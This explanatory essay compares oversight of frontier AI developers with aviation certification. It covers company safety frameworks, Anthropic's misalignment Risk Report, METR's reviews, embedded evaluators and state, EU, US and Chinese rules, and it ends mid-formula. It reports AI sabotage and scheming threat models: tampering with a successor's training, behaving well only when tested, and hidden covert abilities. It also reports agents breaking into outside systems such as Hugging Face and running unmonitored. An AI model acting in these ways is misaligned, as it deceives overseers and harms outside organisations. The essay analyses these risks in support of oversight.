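Anthropic's second signatory, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could provide some separation, but the policy describes the officer as a designated member of staff and does not require independence from research or sales. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and approves the development and release of models under it, jobs that aviation divides. The policy contains no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

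At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the complete Risk Report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. If a breach report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must receive it. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside firm to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

OpenAI's board has the clearest power to overrule management. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release, but the committee doesn't have to approve each one.

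None of the six frameworks has an equivalent of the American military's user representative, who speaks for the people exposed to the risk. The risks of a frontier model fall mostly on the public, who are harder to represent.

### Companies have changed their own limits

The ATO needs its overseer's approval to change its safety manual. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

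Anthropic issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version in force in 2025 already allowed interim measures when the full safeguards were not ready. The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member explained that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

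Two weeks before that change, Anthropic had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A limit that depends on such assessments does little to protect a company from its own optimism, even if it promises to pause. But abandoning the promise still removed the main consequence of crossing the limit.

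In a smaller example from 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. The new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. Anthropic had also failed to design its tests in one area to show a required safety margin. It concluded that the science could not yet support a precise margin and replaced the requirement with a more general one. Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, but in both cases it was able to relax a requirement it had missed.

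Some revisions have instead added oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

OpenAI has also moved away from a fixed limit. Its first framework, published in December 2023, barred the release of any model whose risk was still above medium after safeguards. That resembled the ATO's rule on predicted residual risk. Under the 2025 edition, the company's leadership instead decides whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

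### What happens if a rival goes ahead

OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

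Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic makes its firmest commitments conditional on what its competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, a term it reserves for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
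- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches their safeguards.

The most worrying case is the one in between, where a single competitor is close behind with weak safeguards and neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has not promised to.

The FAA applies the same minimum requirements to all airlines, so an airline can't justify flying with a defective warning system by arguing that another airline already does. AI developers have no common regulator that sets such requirements, which is why these clauses exist. The clauses also allow the least careful company to influence how much risk the others accept.

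### How Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Anthropic is most concerned about a model that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive systems, and that could carry out sabotage with irreversible effects. Anthropic thinks this could happen inside AI companies in the near term. For example, a model that helps build its successor could tamper with the successor's training or the evidence about its safety.

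Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July 2026, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Under the company's policy, in-house experts draft each risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. The board and the Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal comments afterwards.

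Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low". Its previous report, in February, had rated it "very low". The argument has eight claims, most of which fall into three groups:

1. **Ability.** The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. **Inclination.** Harm from the misalignment that Anthropic knows about should be low, and severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have escaped notice.
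3. **Protection.** If a model did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring, restricted access and code review would probably prevent the harm in most of the cases considered.

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind of evidence alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

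Combining evidence in this way is reasonable if the pieces are independent, as with the failure probabilities that aircraft engineers multiply. Here the tests could share a weakness, because a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well for that reason might pass several kinds of test at once, as earlier models might have done. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. It also acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

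The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, in which Claude is the product being assessed. This review may catch errors, but it is not independent evidence that Claude can be trusted.

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights an incident from the company's report in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. These admissions are useful to readers, but they also count against the claim that safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model.

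### METR's review

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument in October. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk from the July models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe of this kind. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

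They were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

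METR's agreement therefore gives limited support to Anthropic's process. Suppose an overseer agreed that a runway was safe, but mainly because few aircraft used it, and doubted that its warning lights worked. The runway could stay open for now, but the case for its safety would fail once traffic increased. The case for Anthropic's models has the same weakness, because their capabilities increase with each generation. Anthropic accepts in its policy that an early safety case may rely heavily on what models can't do, and that it will need stronger evidence later.

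METR published its review two months after Anthropic published the report, and more than three months after the date the report covers. The models were already in use, so the review could not affect the original decision to accept their risk. An FAA manager has to sign before a change begins, whereas Anthropic may use a new model internally before publishing an analysis of the model's risks. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

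New evidence doesn't necessarily reopen the decision. Under the policy, certain new models trigger an additional analysis between reports, but an incident does not. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration had caused the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This suggests that a company interpreting its own incidents may first settle on the more comfortable explanation.

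### A threshold that is hard to pin down

METR also reviewed the August report's judgement about the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

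Under Anthropic's policy, one way to cross the threshold is for the rate of AI progress to double, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. The public Risk Report stated that AI had not yet made the company's research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version made this claim with less certainty, and that METR calculated from one of its indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast.

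Research speed and the rate of progress are different quantities, so that figure does not prove that Anthropic crossed its threshold. But the company had revised the definition on 8 July, one week before the report's coverage date. It clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow overall progress by as much. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this difficult to define.

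A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which triggers the commitments about competitors and may require Anthropic to obtain an external review. Anthropic itself defines the threshold, measures progress towards it and decides whether a model has crossed it.

### Decisions to wait

Developers sometimes decide not to proceed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes a delay to Mythos in a list of costly safety decisions that Mowshowitz reproduces. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, September 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards, after a series of incidents.

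On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic wants to use it to improve alignment and the security that protects the model from theft. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

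Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Much of the progress would continue during the delay because the company's other research would continue.

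The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to each new model. Lifland projected that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. All these figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. They also measure only how long capabilities would be delayed, and six weeks of security work could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

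These decisions show that a developer's management can restrain itself at some commercial cost. But Anthropic chose the standard that its next model must meet before training, and it will also decide when it has met that standard. By contrast, an ATO manager who wants to begin before the safety measures are in place needs someone else's agreement.

### Why the companies keep the decision

Anthropic presents its approach as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reported that an executive made a similar point to TIME. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

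Amodei adds that a company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The companies also want flexibility, because the science is immature. Cotra pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Anthropic found that fixed lists of future safeguards were too rigid, and it describes its external reviews as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for them.

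Competition explains why a company might refuse to bind itself to a limit that its rivals ignore, but not why the chief executive should be the one to apply whatever limit remains. Anthropic could keep its flexibility and still give its board, or the Trust, a vote on every Risk Report, as it already does when the case depends on marginal risk. Immature science is a reason for oversight as well as for flexibility, because commercial pressure can easily distort a judgement that is hard to check.

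Anthropic makes these decisions internally, but writes in its policy that third parties should probably determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects such government decisions to involve contested judgements, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public.

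## What outsiders can now see, delay or forbid

Few outsiders can stop an AI developer that has judged its own risk acceptable. Independent evaluators can examine some companies' evidence and publish their conclusions, but only because those companies have agreed. California and New York require developers to make disclosures but don't require them to get permission. The European Union can order a model off its market. The US government held back models from two companies in June 2026 without publishing the test it applied. China reviews public AI services before they launch, mainly for the content they might produce.

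| Outside body | Basis of its power | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Nothing |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreements with the company | Selected models and records, and in some cases staff | Nothing |
| California and, from January 2027, New York | State law | Published policies, risk summaries and incident reports | Nothing, though a company breaks the law if it releases a model without the required report |
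| EU AI Office | AI Act | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | Availability in the EU, usually after release |
| US government | Export-control law and informal pressure | What developers agree to share | A release, as it showed in June 2026 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules on generative AI | The company's safety assessment and the working service | The opening of a service to the public |

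### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before the public sees it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, gives the example of the 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than a final test would have taken place.

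In September, after details of that attack emerged, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the accord as one reason for the company's programme.

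Anthropic began giving outside researchers employee-level access in October, starting with six people from METR. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

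Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms give METR more freedom to publish than it had earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave it access to their best internal models, but each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

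The right to publish has produced real criticism, such as METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report. But readers may have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, though the categories it had announced three weeks earlier were much narrower. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

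METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table prevents a company from hiding that evidence is missing, but it does not let other experts check the conclusions. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar problems. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of the two pilots.

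| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to in-house risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| What the company may have removed | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
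| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether the redaction was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The public will therefore learn least about internal models, which Apollo considers the most important to examine early. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's staff take no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

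Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if it found the gap in the logs, but otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within the access it has. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole and considered the partners credible,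 but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees matters because an outsider often doesn't know which records to ask for. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that evaluators may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

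None of these evaluators can delay a release. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected that METR has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but it can still find errors and make them public.

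Transluce's pilot comes closest to giving an outsider a way to get a release halted. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee can halt a release, but Transluce could not require it to do so or to respond.

### What California and New York require

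A company can withdraw from an agreement, but two American states require some disclosures by law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control.

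The duties apply at several points in a model's life:

- Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

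The regular summaries cover models that a company uses only internally, which the EU Code does not cover. California's officials can therefore learn about such a model's risks before any release, although the public normally can't see the summaries. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

Under SB 53, a developer sets its own risk thresholds in a framework it publishes. The law does not define an acceptable level of risk, require an outside test or let the state refuse a release. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's consent. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's revenue threshold. The law's most useful effect may be that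 it makes a developer's published commitments enforceable until the developer changes them.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

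The abandoned ban would not have required a licence, so the developer would still have made the first judgement. But the attorney general could have sued over the decision to release a model, not just over a missing report or a broken promise.

Both laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to discourage state regulation of AI. The order directs White House advisers to work with Congress on legislation that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It can't repeal state laws itself, so their requirements remain unless Congress or a court removes them.

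### How the EU can take a model off the market

The European Commission has much stronger powers than either state. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now enforces them through the AI Office, which can take progressively stronger measures against a developer.

The AI Office can demand documents and other information about a model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. For these evaluations, it can require the developer to provide access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to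 source code. The AI Office can fine a company that refuses this kind of access, whereas an embedded evaluator has to negotiate for it.

The Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act these instructions are "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

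These powers differ from an aviation certificate mainly in who has to act first. An aircraft manufacturer has to wait for the FAA's findings, whereas the AI Office usually has to gather evidence and justify intervening while the public is already using the model.

Delaying a release matters more when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once they are published, anyone can copy them, and a recall can't retrieve those copies. If users reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can still switch it off after release.

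The Act also doesn't define how much systemic risk is too much, so the AI Office has no equivalent of the FAA's one-in-a-billion guideline to measure a company's own criteria against.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The amendments would not delay the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and they would give the AI Office more responsibility for applications that a developer builds on its own model. In early December 2026, the enforcement powers over general-purpose models were four months old, and it was too early to tell how readily the Office would order a restriction against a large company.

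### The test that Washington has not published

In October 2026, the legal publication Lawfare described American practice as a de facto licensing system for AI models, with many questions still open. Developers appear to need the government's agreement to release some of their best models, though no statute requires a licence.

The government's earlier checks were voluntary. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

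The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security, which publishes legal analysis of national security policy, argued that the order could not lawfully have done so because it invoked no statute authorising such a system. A court would quickly block an attempt to run one without that authority.

But on 12 June, before the government had put the voluntary framework into effect, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos available to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Even a ban limited to foreigners can stop a general release, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, and an online service may not know its users' citizenship. Anthropic restored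 the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

OpenAI's next release was also limited. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that on 26 June the company confirmed it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI did this under government pressure, without a formal ban, but the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier had given it good reason to think that refusing could harm the company. Also on 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory preapproval.

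The government acted over security concerns, but it published no threshold of capability or risk that developers could have used to determine in advance whether they could release a model. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. He thought the Trump administration had not hired the experts it needed because it had dismissed the risks for too long.

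A written framework might have answered some of these objections. The administration reportedly finalised one in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test for hacking ability could help an attacker. But the government could still publish who decides, which kinds of danger count, how long a review may last and how a company can appeal. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a problem before 1 July, whether the government changed its mind, or whether it would treat a competitor's model the same way.

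Courts may not force the government to give the missing explanation either. Just Security's argument applies to a general licensing system with no basis in statute, but Congress has given the Commerce Department broad authority over exports and exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual rules on administrative procedure and judicial review. A company can still bring some claims, such as a constitutional one, but it has fewer ways to make the government justify a decision than under most regulatory laws.

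The June episode showed that an outside authority can hold back a frontier model within days, a speed similar to that of the FAA's emergency airworthiness directives. But in a directive, the FAA identifies the unsafe condition and specifies what operators must do about it, so they know what would end the grounding. Moreover, export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries and others who might misuse it, not to determine whether a model's residual risk is acceptable. A model that is dangerous in its own developer's hands may not involve an export at all.

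### China's review before a service opens

China has the clearest requirement for permission before release. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most general-purpose chatbots. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national office makes the final decision. A service built on a model that has already passed can usually register locally through a simpler process.

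Officials review the company's assessment and can test the service themselves. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the national filing. The authorities can later order a provider to correct a problem or suspend its service.

China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements for the assessment in February 2024 and later turned them into a national standard. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services such as medical advice. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. In a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to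 refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

A company can therefore learn in advance what it must show, which it could not do in Washington in June 2026. But these figures have the same weakness as xAI's limits. They measure how often a model gives a forbidden answer, not how much harm the answer could cause. Answering one prohibited question in 20 may be tolerable if the answer is an offensive remark, but not if it is instructions for making a nerve agent.

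The review covers some severe dangers indirectly, since its first group of risks includes threats to national security and the promotion of terrorism. It has no dedicated test of whether a model could substantially help build a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or escape human control. A 2023 draft of the technical requirements directed developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

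The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it for its own research without passing the review. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, does address loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons, but it is guidance that a developer does not need to satisfy before launching a service.

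## What an outside approver would need in order to judge

Before a manufacturer applies to certify an airliner, it can find out which requirements the design must meet and what kinds of evidence the FAA accepts. No outside body could yet give an AI developer equivalent information. Such a body would need the legal power to refuse approval, but it would also have to know which decision it was approving, how much risk was too much, what evidence to demand and who could assess it.

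An imaginary developer has trained a new model and wants to run 10,000 copies of it as agents in its research division, where they will write code, run experiments and help train the next model. It plans to sell the model to the public three months later.

### Which decision to approve

If the developer needs approval only for the release, the agents will work for three months before anyone outside has to approve anything. During that time the agents could tamper with the next model's training or break into another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A thief could also steal the model. None of these harms depends on a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that outside auditors examine internal use, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as its public products.

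An approver could step in at four points:

| What needs approval | What the approver could examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The plan, the security and the abilities the developer predicts | Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet |
| Internal use | The model, its permissions and the monitoring | Models and the software around them change constantly |
| A release | The finished model and its safeguards against misuse | The internal risks have already arisen |
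| The organisation | Security, records, staff and decision-making | The risk of a particular model remains open |

Approval before training has the advantage that the company has not yet spent the money or come to rely on the model. But the approver would have to work from forecasts, and could mainly ask whether the company's security and monitoring would be good enough for the model it expected.

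A regulator could also limit the computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable, without judging individual models. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) attempts to define the work such a limit would cover. This is difficult because a company could relabel its work. Improving a model's ability to find bugs, for example, might count as safety research, product development or capability research. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let the important work escape the limit. Such a limit would slow development and give safety research more time, but it would not establish whether the 10,000 agents are safe to run.

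An outside approver would have to look at how the developer uses its models internally. It can't examine every small update, so it would have to approve limits within which the developer could make its own changes, much as the FAA's operations specifications list what an airline may do. The developer might get permission to run AI agents on ordinary research code but not on the code that monitors those agents, and it would have to apply again before widening their access. This works only if the developer keeps to the limits when nobody is checking, which is a reason to approve the organisation as well. Release would still need a separate decision, because millions of outside users can misuse a model in ways that the developer's own researchers probably would not.

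### How much risk is too much

The approver then needs a criterion, and there are three main kinds. A risk limit caps the probability of a given amount of harm. A capability limit restricts what a model can do. A safeguard requirement specifies the protection that must be in place, such as a monitor that catches a certain share of sabotage attempts.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed that companies defined their limits by capability and did not seem to use risk limits. They considered risk limits more principled, since the point is to prevent harm, but harder to apply reliably. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, use that figure to help set capability limits, and rely mainly on those limits when making decisions.

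A made-up calculation shows why they were cautious. Suppose a regulator allows one mass-casualty attack with a model's help in 10,000 years. The developer estimates that ten groups a year will seriously try, that one in 100 will get past the safeguards, and that one in 100 of those will succeed because of the model:

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 attacks a year, or one in 1,000 years

The model fails by a factor of ten. But if each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one attack in 37 years to one in 27,000 years. There are too few past cases to narrow these estimates by counting. A developer that wanted the model to pass could therefore choose slightly lower inputs, and a reviewer would struggle to prove those inputs wrong.

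Even so, the calculation has some use, because it requires the developer to state its assumptions and indicates which one matters most. For the model to pass with the other two figures unchanged, the safeguards must stop 999 groups in 1,000. An approver could make that a requirement and test whether the safeguards meet it.

Work since 2024 has mostly produced the other two kinds of criterion. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and most of the thresholds they later published describe capabilities. The tiers that the EU Code requires are also based mainly on capabilities.

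Who should set the criterion depends partly on what kind of criterion it is. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators should ultimately set risk limits. The case for this is strong, because the public bears most of the risk and has not agreed to it. Which capability corresponds to that risk is a technical question that developers know more about than anyone, so a regulator could let them propose an answer and then challenge it. The FAA similarly sets the requirement and lets a manufacturer propose how to show compliance.

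### OpenAI's proposal for a shared capability limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits together. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2. If it gives a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss:

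loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

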